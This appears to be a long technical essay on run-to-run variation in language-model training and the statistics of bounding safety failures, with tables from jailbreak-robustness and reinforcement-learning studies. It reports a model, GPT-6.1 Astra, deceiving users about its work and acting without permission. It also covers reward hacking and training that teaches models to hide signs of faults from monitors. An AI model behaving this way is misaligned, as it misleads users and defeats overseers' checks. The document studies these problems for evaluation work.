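Extreme-value theory is designed to estimate the probability of events worse than any observed. Hydrologists, for example, use it to estimate the height of a flood that comes once in a thousand years from a much shorter record. For many distributions, the amounts by which values exceed a high level u approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution,

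P(θ − u > y, given θ > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Here σ sets the scale and ξ the shape. The tail is heavy if ξ is positive, falls off exponentially if ξ is zero, and ends at a finite value if ξ is negative. To estimate p, the evaluator calculates this probability at y = τ − u and multiplies it by the share of runs above u.

Suppose 10 of 100 runs have a θ above 4%, none has a θ above the 6% threshold, and the fitted σ is 0.5 points.

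| Shape ξ | Estimated p |
|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.003% |
| 0 | 0.18% |
| 0.2 | 0.53% |

With only ten values above u, the standard error of ξ is about 0.3, which is too large to tell these three shapes apart. The three estimates differ by a factor of more than 150. All are well below the 3% upper bound from counting 100 clean runs, but only because the method assumes that the observed tail continues smoothly past τ.

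A separate cluster of failed runs violates that assumption. The theory describes what happens as u approaches the top of the distribution. If some runs fail 60% of the items, the top of the distribution lies inside the failure cluster, and a level of 4% is too low for the theory to apply. The excesses above 4% describe only the worst of the successful runs.

### A cluster that no run has entered

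When every run has succeeded, no statistical method can tell from the measured values alone whether the pipeline sometimes fails. Consider two pipelines whose successful runs have exactly the same distribution. The first never fails, while the second puts a share w of its runs in a failure cluster. If n runs of the second pipeline all succeed, their values have the same distribution as n runs of the first. A fitted curve, a test for two peaks or an extrapolated tail can't distinguish the pipelines, because each uses only those values.

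The only evidence about w is that no run failed, so its upper bound still comes from the zero-failure count and is 26% after ten clean runs. A method that always reported a bound of 9% after ten clean runs would be wrong 35% of the time for a pipeline that fails one run in ten. To justify the smaller bound, the developer needs evidence beyond the ten scores, such as an independent reason to believe that the failure cluster does not exist.

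## Whether safety behaviour stays the same when a model is trained again

The runs that split into two groups differed on arithmetic, grammar and exam questions. A developer who retrains a chat model also needs to know whether the new model will still refuse harmful requests. Developers usually train refusal during post-training, and ordinary benchmarks don't measure refusal.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, studied how fine-tuning a model for a harmless purpose affects its refusal of unsafe requests. They fine-tuned two small open models, Llama with one billion parameters and Mistral with seven billion, on two harmless question-and-answer datasets. They trained each combination five times, changing only the seed. They then gave every model 440 unsafe instructions, and another language model judged whether each response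 complied.

In every combination, fine-tuning substantially raised the share of unsafe instructions that the model carried out, but the size of the rise depended on the seed. In the most extreme case, a Llama model after four passes through one collection, the share ranged from 73% to 82% across seeds.

Some of that gap may be noise in the test. The models appear to have sampled their answers at random, so the same model would score differently if tested twice. With one answer to each of 440 instructions, sampling adds a standard deviation of at most 2 points, and the highest and lowest of five scores would then typically differ by less than 5 points. A nine-point gap is unlikely to be noise alone, but it is the largest among 20 combinations of model, data and training length, so chance probably widened it. A researcher comparing single runs could still mistake such a gap for the effect of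 a safety remedy.

### 150 models from 75 pretraining runs

All five runs in each of those combinations started from the same pretrained model. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, also varied the pretraining. They started from 75 one-billion-parameter models released by the DataDecide project, which had pretrained three models with different seeds on each of 25 data recipes. Each recipe was a body of text with its own rules for filtering and mixing, and each seed set both the starting weights and the data order.

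Chang and colleagues gave all 75 models the same post-training, which included examples of refusing harmful requests. They ran it twice for each model, with two seeds that changed only the order of the training examples, producing 150 models.

Each model answered 3,212 prompts designed to get a harmful request past its refusal training. It answered each prompt 20 times, and WildGuard, an automatic judge, classified each answer as a refusal or not. A model's failure rate on a prompt is the share of its answers that were not refusals, and its overall failure rate θ is the average over all prompts.

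Two models with the same θ can fail on different prompts. To measure this, Chang and colleagues correlated one model's 3,212 failure rates with another's. A correlation of 1 would mean the two sets of rates rise and fall together exactly.

Sampling noise lowers the correlation, because even two identical models would give somewhat different sets of 20 answers. The researchers corrected for this with a formula that Charles Spearman published in 1904,

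corrected r = r / √(ρ_a × ρ_b).

Here r is the observed correlation, and ρ_a and ρ_b are the two models' reliabilities. A model's reliability is the correlation expected between its failure rates and a second set of rates measured from 20 fresh answers per prompt. The researchers estimated it by correlating the rates from the odd-numbered answers with those from the even-numbered ones. If that correlation is h, the reliability is 2h/(1 + h), which is higher than h because each half contains only ten answers per prompt.

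In an early set of twelve models that all used one recipe, the reliabilities were about 0.945. The observed correlation between models from the same pretraining run averaged 0.930, or 0.984 after dividing by 0.945 to correct for reliability. For models from different runs, the average was 0.767, or 0.811 after the correction. The gap between the two kinds of pair is large even without the correction.

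### Which prompts a model fails on

The table gives averages over all 25 recipes. A reliable failure is a prompt on which a model fails at least 90% of the time. For the 10% of prompts on which one model fails most often, the last column gives the other model's failure rate as a fraction of the first model's.

| What the two models share | Corrected correlation (95% interval) | Reliable failures of one that are also reliable failures of the other | Relative failure rate on the worst tenth of prompts |
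|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run and recipe | 0.984 (0.982 to 0.985) | 75.0% | 99.4% |
| Recipe only | 0.811 (0.804 to 0.817) | 60.9% | 93.1% |
| Neither | 0.779 (0.766 to 0.788) | 58.7% | 91.9% |

A new pretraining run lowers the correlation by 0.173, and a new recipe lowers it by only another 0.032. Ranking the three kinds of pair by correlation gave the same order in all 25 recipes. Based on the squared correlations, one model's failures account for 97% of the variation between prompts in the other's failures when both models come from one pretraining run, and 66% when they come from two runs on the same data.

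Retraining therefore doesn't produce entirely new failures. The prompts that most often defeat one model defeat a model from another run only about 7% less often. Some of this agreement has little to do with training, because some requests are harder to refuse and some wordings are more effective. When Chang and colleagues subtracted the average effect of each request and each wording on a subset of 1,212 prompts, the gap in correlation between pairs of models from the same run and pairs from different runs rose from 0.210 to 0.525.

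The figures on reliable failures are more useful to a developer who keeps a list of prompts that defeated the old model. About 39% of a new run's reliable failures were not reliable failures of the old model. The figure is 25% even for two models from the same pretraining run, partly because a prompt with a true failure rate near the 90% threshold can land on either side of it by chance. The old list is still worth running on the new model, but the developer also needs to search for new failures. Chang and colleagues likewise conclude that a new pretraining run may need its own red-teaming, a deliberate search for prompts that defeat a model's safeguards.

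Rankings of prompt wordings also carry over poorly from one pretraining run to another. Of 91 wordings, the one that most often succeeded against one model was also the most successful against a second in 67% of pairs from the same pretraining run, and in 27% of pairs from different runs on the same data. Each wording appeared in only 5 to 24 prompts, so noise explains part of the disagreement in both cases.

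The failures are distinctive enough to identify the run, though, so the differences between runs are not just noise. Chang and colleagues took one model from each of the 75 pretraining runs and matched it to the most similar model from the other post-training seed. They found the right run every time, and 98% of the time with only 50 randomly chosen prompts. When a model came from a run they had not used as a reference, they tried to identify its data recipe instead, and succeeded for only 24 of 50 models.

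They also mention earlier work on BERT that found the opposite, with a new pretraining seed changing the models' predictions less than a new fine-tuning seed did. One possible reason is that fine-tuning BERT usually adds a new final layer with random starting weights, whereas the post-training seeds here changed only the order of the examples.

### How often a model fails

A correlation does not measure the overall level of failure. If one model fails exactly ten percentage points more often than another on every prompt, their correlation is still 1. The researchers saw a similar pattern when they checked their post-training on another model, OLMo 2, and changed only the seed of the final stage. The corrected correlations with the first version were between 0.981 and 0.989, but the refusal rate on one collection of prompts was 52.9% with the first seed and 46.6% and 48.1% with two others.

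They therefore analysed the overall failure rate separately and divided its variance across the 150 models into components.

| Source | Share of the variance in the overall failure rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Data recipe | 49% | 12% to 70% |
| Pretraining run | 32% | 16% to 59% |
| Post-training seed | 19% | 11% to 37% |

The data recipe thus strongly affects how often a model fails, but has little effect on which prompts it fails on. The intervals are too wide to show that the recipe matters more than the pretraining run. But a developer who repeats both stages on the same data still gets new values for the last two components, which together account for about half the variance.

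By the judge's labels, a single model's failure rate estimates its recipe's average with a standard error of 3.44 percentage points. The averages of the 25 recipes vary about as much, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. If a researcher compares two recipes using one model from each, there is a 23.4% chance that the result contradicts the ranking based on all six models per recipe. Using three pretraining runs per recipe cuts the standard error to 1.99 points.

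For any one recipe, three acceptable runs lower the upper bound on p, the chance that a fresh run exceeds a threshold, only to 63%. The second post-training seed doesn't lower it further, because it reuses the same three pretraining runs.

Combining the results from all 25 recipes gives a bound on the average of p, the chance that a new run exceeds a chosen failure rate. After a correction for the judge's errors, the failure rates of the 150 models ranged from 21% to 36%. If someone had set a threshold of 40% in advance, none of the 75 pretraining runs would have exceeded it, so the average of p would be at most 3.9%, with 95% confidence. An individual recipe could still have a much higher p, because the same results are compatible with a p of 63% for one recipe and zero for the other 24.

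If we assume that failure rates are normally distributed with the same standard deviation in every recipe, we can also use the other recipes to help estimate the spread. Pooling the standard deviation across all 75 runs lowers the normal tolerance limit for 95% of runs from 7.7 standard deviations above a recipe's three-run average to about 2.7, or from 26 points to 9. Like any limit that assumes a normal distribution, this one would be too low if the recipe occasionally produced a much worse model.

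### Repeating a run from its own seed

Chang and colleagues tested whether a developer could avoid all this variation by reusing a recorded seed. They pretrained one of the 75 models twice more with its original seed, code and data order. The starting weights matched the original's bit for bit. They then applied the same post-training with four seeds to the original and to both reruns.

The average corrected correlation between models from these three runs, which reused the same seed, was 0.844. On the same recipe, the average was 0.814 between models from runs with different seeds and 0.985 between models from a single run. Reusing the seed therefore raised the correlation by only about 18% of the difference between those two averages.

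Even this small advantage may be due to chance. The interval for the difference, 0.021 to 0.040, accounts for variation between prompts but not between pretraining runs. The researchers repeated only one seed, and the three pairs of runs with different seeds already ranged from 0.793 to 0.833. On harmless prompts, the runs with the same seed were less alike (0.819) than those with different seeds (0.851).

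The runs diverge because of hardware arithmetic that the seed doesn't control. In a short test of three runs with the same seed and type of GPU, nearly all of the model's blocks of weights differed after the first training step. By the end of full pretraining, the distance between the original's weights and the first rerun's was 94% of the distance between two runs with different seeds. Summers and Dinneen had found the same amplification of small differences in the accuracy of small image classifiers.

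Two further runs shared only the starting weights or only the data order with the original. The correlation was 0.822 for models that shared either one and 0.823 for models that shared neither, so neither factor had a detectable effect by itself.

Recording the seed therefore does little to protect a developer against losing a model that has passed its safety tests. Unless the developer also makes the arithmetic deterministic, which Chang and colleagues did not, pretraining again from the same seed gives a model whose failures differ from the original's nearly as much as those of any other new run.

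Safety behaviour stays much more stable when the pretrained model is saved and only the post-training is repeated. Chang and colleagues repeated the post-training of twelve models with the same seeds, changing only how they divided the work among GPUs. The corrected correlation between the old and new versions was 0.9999, and refusal rates on the seven prompt collections shifted by at most 2.2 points. This agrees with Kwok and colleagues' finding that pretrained networks are much more stable under small disturbances than freshly initialised ones.

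A model's safety behaviour may change even when developers reuse most of a pretraining run. Chang and colleagues describe work from 2026 by Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, who compared branches of one pretraining run that differed only in the last 1% of their training text. The branches refused similarly after supervised fine-tuning, but differently after completing the same full post-training. A developer who updates a model by adding a little recent text at the end of pretraining should therefore repeat the safety tests, even if the post-training stays the same.

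### The judge and the size of the models

WildGuard often counted refusals as failures. Two of the researchers labelled 400 answers by hand and confirmed only about 53% of the failures WildGuard had reported, although it missed very few real ones. For each of the two sources of prompts, they multiplied the failure rate by the share of reported failures they had confirmed. This correction lowered the average failure rate from 52.8% to 27.8%, with a 95% interval from 23.0% to 32.4%.

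Such errors could also distort the correlations. Two models from the same pretraining run often write nearly identical answers, so the judge may make the same mistake on both, which would make the models look more alike than they are. To check this, the two researchers labelled 1,200 answers from four models without knowing which model wrote each one. With their labels, the uncorrected correlation was 0.156 higher for models from the same run than for models from different runs, with an interval from 0.036 to 0.294. With the judge's labels for the same answers, it was 0.203 higher. The difference is therefore probably real, but the judge's labels may still considerably overstate it.

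The variance shares depend more on the judge. The correction treats every model alike, so if WildGuard makes more mistakes on some models' answers than on others', those mistakes count as differences in behaviour. The hand-labelled sample had only about 16 answers per recipe, too few to detect such uneven mistakes.

The models also all come from one family, with at most one billion parameters. On one recipe, the gap in correlation between a shared and a new pretraining run was 0.204 for models with 150 million parameters, 0.211 with 300 million and 0.171 with one billion. There is no sign that the gap is about to disappear, but these models are too small to predict how models hundreds of times larger would behave. The choice of safety data seems to matter less. Replacing the safety data with examples from other public collections changed the gap on that recipe from 0.175 to 0.178.

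### Reinforcement learning with three seeds

Chang and colleagues did not include reinforcement learning, which many developers use as the last stage of post-training. Two other studies from 2026 repeated this stage with three seeds and got very different results.

In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) trained a model with eight billion parameters to decide when an assistant in a group conversation should speak or stay silent. The model wrote out its reasoning before each decision. Reading such reasoning is a useful way to check a model only if the decision depends on it. To test this, Mendi and Bent measured how many decisions changed when they replaced the reasoning with neutral filler, and subtracted the number that changed when they kept its first half. A positive difference means the content of the reasoning affects the decision.

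Before reinforcement learning, the difference was 12.6 percentage points. The table shows the difference after training with each of two rewards. One reward was for correct decisions only, and the other added a bonus when the decision depended on the reasoning.

| Reward | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions only | +4.6 | −7.0 | +11.0 |
| Correct decisions, with the bonus | +8.0 | +11.0 | +6.3 |

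Each of the six results was statistically significant in a test over individual decisions. A researcher with only the second seed of the first reward would have concluded that keeping half the reasoning disturbed decisions more than filler did (p = 0.0015), but the other two seeds would have supported the opposite conclusion. Across runs, the two rewards differ by 5.6 points, about one standard error, so the bonus has no clear effect on the average. Mendi and Bent recommend using the training run rather than the test item as the unit of comparison.

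Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, found much more stable behaviour. They studied a simple form of reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing what the developer wanted. The models had to write programs that were both correct and fast. If the reward tests programs only on small inputs, slow ones can earn it too. The researchers trained models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters under three versions of the reward, using three seeds for each.

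The larger model's programs ran out of time or memory on 17.3% of attempts at hard problems under the loosest of the three rewards and on 8.7% under the strictest, with standard deviations between seeds of 1.3 and 0.9 points. The programs were wrong more often under the strictest reward, 49.0% of the time instead of 37.5%, and this difference was also larger than the variation between seeds. The 7-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern.

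The contrast may arise because Zheng and colleagues measured a behaviour that their rewards directly encouraged or punished, while a reward for correct decisions doesn't determine how much a model relies on its written reasoning. D'Amour and colleagues' account of underspecification would predict more variation in the second case. Mendi and Bent's results are consistent with this, since the three runs with the bonus varied less than the three without it. But with three runs of each, a difference in spread at least this large would arise by chance about one time in eight. The two studies also differ in model, task and measure, so the explanation remains a guess. In both, every run of a given model started from the same checkpoint, so neither can show how much the results would change after a new pretraining run.

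## What repeated frontier training would cost, and what can stand in for it

Researchers repeat pretraining less often than any other stage because it costs the most. Chang and colleagues stopped at one billion parameters for this reason. They report that Madaan and colleagues trained ten seven-billion-parameter models, each of which took about 15,000 A100-hours (hours on a single NVIDIA A100 GPU). To show with 95% confidence that a fresh run has at most a 5% chance of failing, a developer needs 59 runs without a failure. At seven billion parameters, those runs would take about 885,000 A100-hours. A bound of 1% needs 299 such runs, or about 4.5 million A100-hours.

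These are small models by frontier standards. Meta reported that training Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, took 30.84 million hours on the newer and faster H100. By comparison, Gao, Wettig and colleagues trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model in 1,536 H100-hours for *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025).

| Model | One run | 59 runs (p at most 5%) | 299 runs (p at most 1%) |
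|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 billion parameters | 1,536 H100-hours | 91,000 | 459,000 |
| 7 billion parameters | 15,000 A100-hours | 885,000 | 4.5 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 30.84 million H100-hours | 1.8 billion | 9.2 billion |

On 16,000 H100s, roughly the number Meta used, one run of the largest model takes 80 days, so 59 runs in a row would take 13 years.

Dollar figures are scarcer. *Pythia* (2023), which describes a suite of language models built for research, puts the cost of training the suite with 25 seeds at about $10 million and calls this "ruinously expensive". Its developers trained one copy of each model instead. At that price, training the suite 59 times, the number needed for a 5% bound, would cost about $24 million. For frontier models, researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the cost of the largest training runs was growing 2.4-fold each year and would pass a billion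 dollars by 2027. At a billion dollars a run, 59 runs would cost $59 billion. Developers of closed models rarely disclose their training compute, so there is no firm public cost figure for 2026 models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

The first few repeats are the worst value because the upper bound on the chance of failure stays high. It is 95% after one clean run, 78% after two, and 63% after three. A developer who doubles the training budget for a second run could have spent that money on a larger or better-trained model, and a 78% bound is still too high to reassure anyone. A second run can still be useful if it fails, since one failure shows that the pipeline can produce a bad model.

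Llama 3.1 405B took about 4,300 times as much computation as one of the seven-billion-parameter runs, so all 299 of those runs together would use about 7% of its compute. A frontier developer therefore has enough compute to establish a tight bound on the chance of failure for a small model, or for one stage of a large one. Applying any such bound to a fresh frontier run requires a further assumption.

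| What the developer repeats | What varies | What the repeats miss | Assumption about the frontier run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training, from one saved pretrained model | Data order and sampling in post-training | Everything random in pretraining | Another pretraining run would give much the same behaviour |
| The end of pretraining, from one late checkpoint | The last part of the data | Starting weights and most of the data order | Early training settles nothing that the stress test measures |
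| The whole pipeline, with small models | Every source the developer redraws | Effects of size | p changes with size in a known way |
| Nothing; earlier model generations serve as the record | Every source, plus deliberate changes | Which of these caused a difference | The new generation is another draw of the same kind |

### Repeating only the post-training

A developer who keeps the pretrained model and redoes only the post-training, as is common, needs no further assumption. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra but hopes to use the same base model for more reinforcement learning. If it does, every resulting model will share the same pretraining, so only variation in the later stages will matter.

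If the developer will also pretrain again, repeating only the post-training misses most of the variation. In Chang and colleagues' models, the pretraining run accounted for 32% of the variance in the overall failure rate and the post-training seed for 19%. Repeating only the post-training would therefore capture 19/51, or 37%, of the variance between complete runs on the same data, and the estimated standard deviation would be about 61% of its true value. Both shares have wide intervals, so a correction based on them is rough.

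Post-training repeats are even less informative about which attacks work. Chang and colleagues compared how often different prompt wordings succeeded. When one wording led another by 10 to 20 percentage points on one model, the order reversed 2.2% of the time on a model with a new post-training seed and 25.3% of the time on a model from a new pretraining run. For leads above 20 points, the figures were 0.05% and 8.9%. A red team that checked its ranking of attacks only on several post-training seeds would find it almost perfectly stable, and would have little warning of how much a new pretraining run could change it.

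Repeating fine-tuning reveals variation that a longer test cannot. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that the variation between their training runs was roughly twice the sampling error that researchers usually report with a benchmark score. But frontier post-training can include very large reinforcement-learning runs, so repeating only that stage may save less than it would have for Chang and colleagues' models, which had no reinforcement learning.

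### Branching from a late checkpoint

Gao and colleagues could afford only one run for each of their experiments. To estimate how much the results might vary, they finished training their 1.6-billion-parameter model three times from the 90% point, each time with different data. Each of these branches takes a tenth of the compute of a full run, so 59 branches plus the shared first 90% would take about as much as seven full runs.

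The branches averaged 55.7%, 55.5% and 55.6% over ten benchmarks, a standard deviation of 0.1 points. Gao and colleagues concluded that the average is a stable measure. Their new training method had raised it by 1.0 point, which looks large compared with that deviation.

Much of that stability comes from averaging. The standard deviation on single benchmarks reached 0.9 points, but if the ten benchmarks varied independently, the observed spreads would give their average a standard deviation of only about 0.16 points. A stress test usually concerns one behaviour, so the single-benchmark figures are more relevant.

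The branches also share the first 90% of their training, including the starting weights, so the spread between them excludes any variation that arises there. On four benchmarks, we can compare the branches with Madaan and colleagues' complete runs, which differed only in their starting weights.

| Benchmark | Standard deviation, three late branches | Standard deviation, ten complete runs |
|---|---|---|
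| ARC-C | 0.4 | 0.87 |
| HellaSwag | 0.5 | 0.12 |
| PIQA | 0.2 | 0.39 |
| SIQA | 0.6 | 0.51 |

Neither kind of repeat consistently varied more than the other. But the models differ in size and data, Gao and colleagues tested on only 1,000 examples per benchmark, and a standard deviation from three runs is very imprecise. The comparison therefore gives only weak support for using branches to estimate variation in ordinary benchmark scores.

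For safety behaviour, however, late branches should understate the variation between complete runs, because Kwok and colleagues found that networks become less sensitive to small changes as training goes on. Branches can still expose a problem. Chang and colleagues cite work in which changing only the last 1% of the text affected later refusals. A difference between branches is good evidence that a pipeline doesn't determine the behaviour, but agreement leaves the first 90% of training, which the branches share, untested. Zhao and colleagues' partial reinitialisation of a pretrained model has a similar limit, because every repeat inherits the rest of the same pretraining run.

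### Repeating small models and extrapolating

With small models, a developer can redraw every source of variation at once, but then has to extrapolate from, say, one billion parameters to several hundred billion.

Some measurements change slowly with scale. Madaan and colleagues found that variance between seeds stayed roughly constant as their models improved during training, and suggested that their estimates may extrapolate to longer training. The relative spread between Dufour and colleagues' image generators also changed little with model size, as did the gap that Chang and colleagues measured between a shared and a new pretraining run.

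These all measure typical spread or similarity, and the probability of a bad run may behave differently. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, that probability rose and fell with model size, and a cluster of outcomes appeared abruptly. Nobody could have predicted this by fitting a smooth curve to the smaller models.

Even if p does follow a smooth trend, a rare failure makes the trend hard to measure. Suppose p is 0.5% at one size and 1% at a size ten times larger. If it kept doubling with every tenfold increase, it would reach 4% after two more steps. Colas and colleagues' power formula, with p(1 − p) as the variance of a pass-or-fail outcome, shows how many runs would reveal the first doubling with 80% probability:

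N ≈ (1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.005 × 0.995 + 0.01 × 0.99) / 0.005² ≈ 3,700 at each size.

Gao and colleagues' smallest model, with 600 million parameters, took 776 H100-hours to train. Training it 3,700 times would take about 2.9 million H100-hours, nearly a tenth of what Llama 3.1 405B took, and would produce one point on the curve.

Shortening the evaluation to save money can make training runs harder to compare. When Madaan and colleagues estimated HellaSwag scores from 100 selected items, the standard deviation between seeds rose from 0.21 points to 2.06. The short test was adequate for estimating one model's score, but its noise hid differences between runs.

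Developers rely on evidence from smaller runs. In August 2026 OpenAI put its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while it did "smaller-scale training and evaluations", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Its stated aims were to assess the models' behaviour, validate safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. Such evidence applies to the large run only if results from smaller runs are assumed to hold at larger scale.

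### Earlier generations as evidence

A developer whose last five models were acceptable has already paid for five complete runs at or near frontier scale. Littlewood and Strigini's rule for successive software projects puts the chance that the sixth model fails at 1/7, or 14%, if the models are independent trials with the same chance of failure. The five successes could also help justify the prior belief that conservative Bayesian inference needs.

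Successive model generations differ by design, and a change that makes a model more capable can also change how it fails. According to the report quoted by thezvi, GPT-6.1 Astra did worse on alignment tests than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. It was more deceptive about what it had or had not done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission. This change came within a month of GPT-6 Astra's release, and the models' names suggest a minor revision.

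One regression doesn't give a failure rate. With only one run per generation, we also can't separate the effect of the new recipe from chance variation between runs. The deliberate changes may have caused the regression, or another run of the same recipe might have been fine.

### Evaluating the process in simulated worlds

In a short talk, *Evaluating Alignment Processes Rather than Models* (2025), Adam Kalai, who works on safety at OpenAI, proposed testing the alignment process itself. He uses "alignment process" to mean the program that people write to produce a trained and aligned model, with the weights as its output. He said there was no paper on the idea yet, although it drew loosely on a 2021 paper from his time at Microsoft Research.

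The evaluator builds many simulated environments, each with its own synthetic training data and simulated actors. The training process runs from the start in each environment and produces a different model each time. A program attached to the environment decides whether the run failed. It might check whether the AI took control or whether a malicious user destroyed everyone with its help, or it might compare the simulated world with and without the AI. Because the consequences are simulated, the evaluator can let a disaster run its course.

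Kalai's guarantee applies to environments drawn at random from a distribution. If the process does not fail on the sampled environments, it is unlikely to fail on new ones from the same distribution. He left out the details of the theorem, but the zero-failure count gives a simple version. If the process runs in 59 independently drawn environments without failing, its failure rate is at most 5%, with 95% confidence. This rate accounts for variation in both the environment and the seed.

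He raises the main objection himself. The environment that matters is the real world, so the evaluator has to devise a distribution from which the real world is a plausible draw. To make "plausible" more precise, suppose a share w of the sampled environments resembles the real world in every respect that matters. If the overall failure rate is p, the failure rate within that share can be as high as p/w. If p is bounded at 5% and w is 10%, the process could still fail in half of the realistic environments. If w is below 5%, it could fail in all of them.

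Kalai replies that a broad range of simulations should still be better than one. An evaluator who builds a single simulation and gets it wrong has no guarantee, while one of a varied set may reveal the problem. He compares this to testing a treatment on many humans, or even animals, before giving it to one particular person. This is a reasonable argument for using varied simulations to find failures, but a weaker one for using them to bound the chance of failure, since simulations built by the same people may all omit the same thing.

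The proposal also incurs the cost of repeated training, because each environment needs a complete training run and enough synthetic data to simulate a whole world. Kalai calls the process expensive and says it must become more efficient before it is practical. With current methods, the models in the simulations would have to be small, so the developer would need the assumption about scale as well as the one about the distribution.

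### Testing the model that the developer will release

A developer can also set aside the pipeline and test the one model that it plans to release. How much a pass is worth depends on the pipeline all the same. Let d be the detection rate, the probability that a bad model fails the test, and f the false-alarm rate, the probability that a good one does. A fresh run is bad and passes with probability p(1 − d), and is good and passes with probability (1 − p)(1 − f). By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a model which passes is bad is

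P(bad | pass) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

Suppose that 90% of runs are bad and that the test is right 90% of the time for good and bad models alike. Out of 100 models, 9 of the 90 bad ones pass and 9 of the 10 good ones pass, so half of the models that pass are bad. The table shows the result for other values of p, with the false-alarm rate held at 10%.

| Share of runs that are bad (p) | Bad share of passing models, test detects 90% | Bad share of passing models, test detects 99% |
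|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | 0.06% |
| 30% | 4.5% | 0.5% |
| 63% | 16% | 1.9% |
| 90% | 50% | 9% |

A good test can replace a very large number of repeated runs. Three clean training runs leave p as high as 63%, but even then, a test that catches 99% of bad models brings the chance that a passing model is bad below 2%. A weak test helps very little. If 99% of runs are bad and good models are only twice as likely to pass as bad ones, 98% of the models that pass are bad.

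Estimating d, the chance that the test catches a bad model, requires models already known to be bad. If the test catches all ten of them in a sample of ten, the exact 95% lower bound on d is only 74%. Using 74% for d in the first example raises the share of passing models that are bad from 50% to 72%. Evaluators can make bad models deliberately by fine-tuning, which is much cheaper than waiting for a pipeline to produce them. The resulting estimate of d holds for accidental failures only if they are as easy to detect as the deliberate ones.

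When a model fails, the developer can discard it and train another until one passes. In the example, 18% of models pass, so the developer needs between five and six runs on average. If each run is good or bad independently of the others, the model that finally passes still has a 50% chance of being bad, however many failed before it.

That proviso matters. Suppose instead that there is a 90% chance the pipeline has a structural flaw that makes every run bad, and that otherwise every run is good. If the first model passes, the chance that it is bad is again 50%. But if four models fail and the fifth passes, the odds are 6,561 to 1 that the fifth is bad, because four failures are strong evidence of the flaw. When all runs share the flaw, retraining only gives the test more chances to pass a bad model by mistake. A developer who sees several failures in a row should therefore suspect the pipeline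 before trusting the first pass.

### Training against the test

The calculation also requires that the developer has not used the test in training, because the detection rate applies to bad models that were not trained to pass it. If the developer adds the test result to the training objective, training will adjust the weights toward passing. For many bad models, a small adjustment may be enough to pass the test by removing the signs of the fault while leaving the fault in place.

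Suppose this happens to half of the bad models that the test would have caught. The detection rate falls from 90% to 45%, and the share of passing models that are bad rises from 50% to 85%. If training makes every model pass, good or bad, the developer learns nothing from the test, because that share is 90%, the same as before any test.

This outcome is likely but not certain, because training against the test could also turn some bad models into good ones, depending on how the fault and its signs are connected in the network. The old values of p and d no longer apply after such training. The developer can't work out the new ones from the pass rate and would need a separate test that played no part in training.

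Discarding models that fail a test, unlike training against the test, leaves each model unchanged, so the original detection rate still applies. Most real development falls somewhere between the two. A team that reads the test results, changes the post-training data and tries again is training against the test through its own decisions, though more slowly and less precisely than gradient descent would. OpenAI's plan to do more reinforcement learning on the GPT-6.1 Astra base model is an example if the team designs the new runs around the tests that the old one failed.

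OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines reflect this concern. They recommend that the automated graders that give rewards not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Monitors read that reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and if rewards also depended on it, training could teach models to leave those signs out.

### Guarantees for whatever model training returns

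*Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) gives a mathematical account of testing a single finished model. It represents the developer's intentions as a large collection of specific requirements, each with a loss function that scores the behaviour, a distribution of examples to measure it on, and a threshold for acceptable average loss. For a self-driving car, one requirement might cover how closely it resembles human driving on ordinary roads, and another how often it collides in hazardous situations. Because the second has its own threshold, better imitation on ordinary roads can't make up for too many collisions in hazardous situations.

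If 𝒯 is a distribution over requirements, the quantity of interest for a model h is

P(h's average loss on a requirement drawn from 𝒯 exceeds its threshold).

This resembles the run-level failure probability, except that here the model is fixed and the requirement is random, rather than the other way around.

The evaluator wants to know whether success on the requirements used in training extends to others. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua score each violation by the square of the amount by which the loss exceeds its threshold, with all losses between 0 and 1. They define the misalignment gap as the average score over 𝒯 minus the average over the training requirements. Their first theorem gives the size of test that estimates this gap to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The evaluator draws

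N = 8 ln(4/δ)/ε² requirements from each of the two groups, and k = 1/ε fresh examples for each,

rounding both numbers up. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that comes to 3,506 newly drawn requirements, the same number of draws from the training requirements, and about 70,000 examples in all.

Testing too few examples per requirement causes an error that adding more requirements can't remove. Suppose each example scores 0 or 1 and a model's true loss is exactly at the threshold of one half, so its true violation is zero. With k examples per requirement, the measured squared violation still averages 1/(8k), because chance sometimes pushes the measured loss above the threshold, and a measured loss below the threshold counts as zero, so it doesn't offset the excess. The same effect made acceptable models fail short stress tests.

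The guarantee holds for whatever model the training process returns. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua assume nothing about the size of the network or how the developer trained it, and the developer doesn't have to repeat the training. But the result covers only that model. It doesn't show how a retrained model will behave, so the evaluator has to test again after retraining.

The result depends mainly on two conditions. First, the model must be fixed before the evaluator draws the fresh requirements, so that it cannot be trained against them. Second, 𝒯 must represent what people actually want, which the paper describes as an open problem. A form of Kalai's objection about the real world applies here too, because a requirement that nobody thought to include in 𝒯 cannot be drawn.

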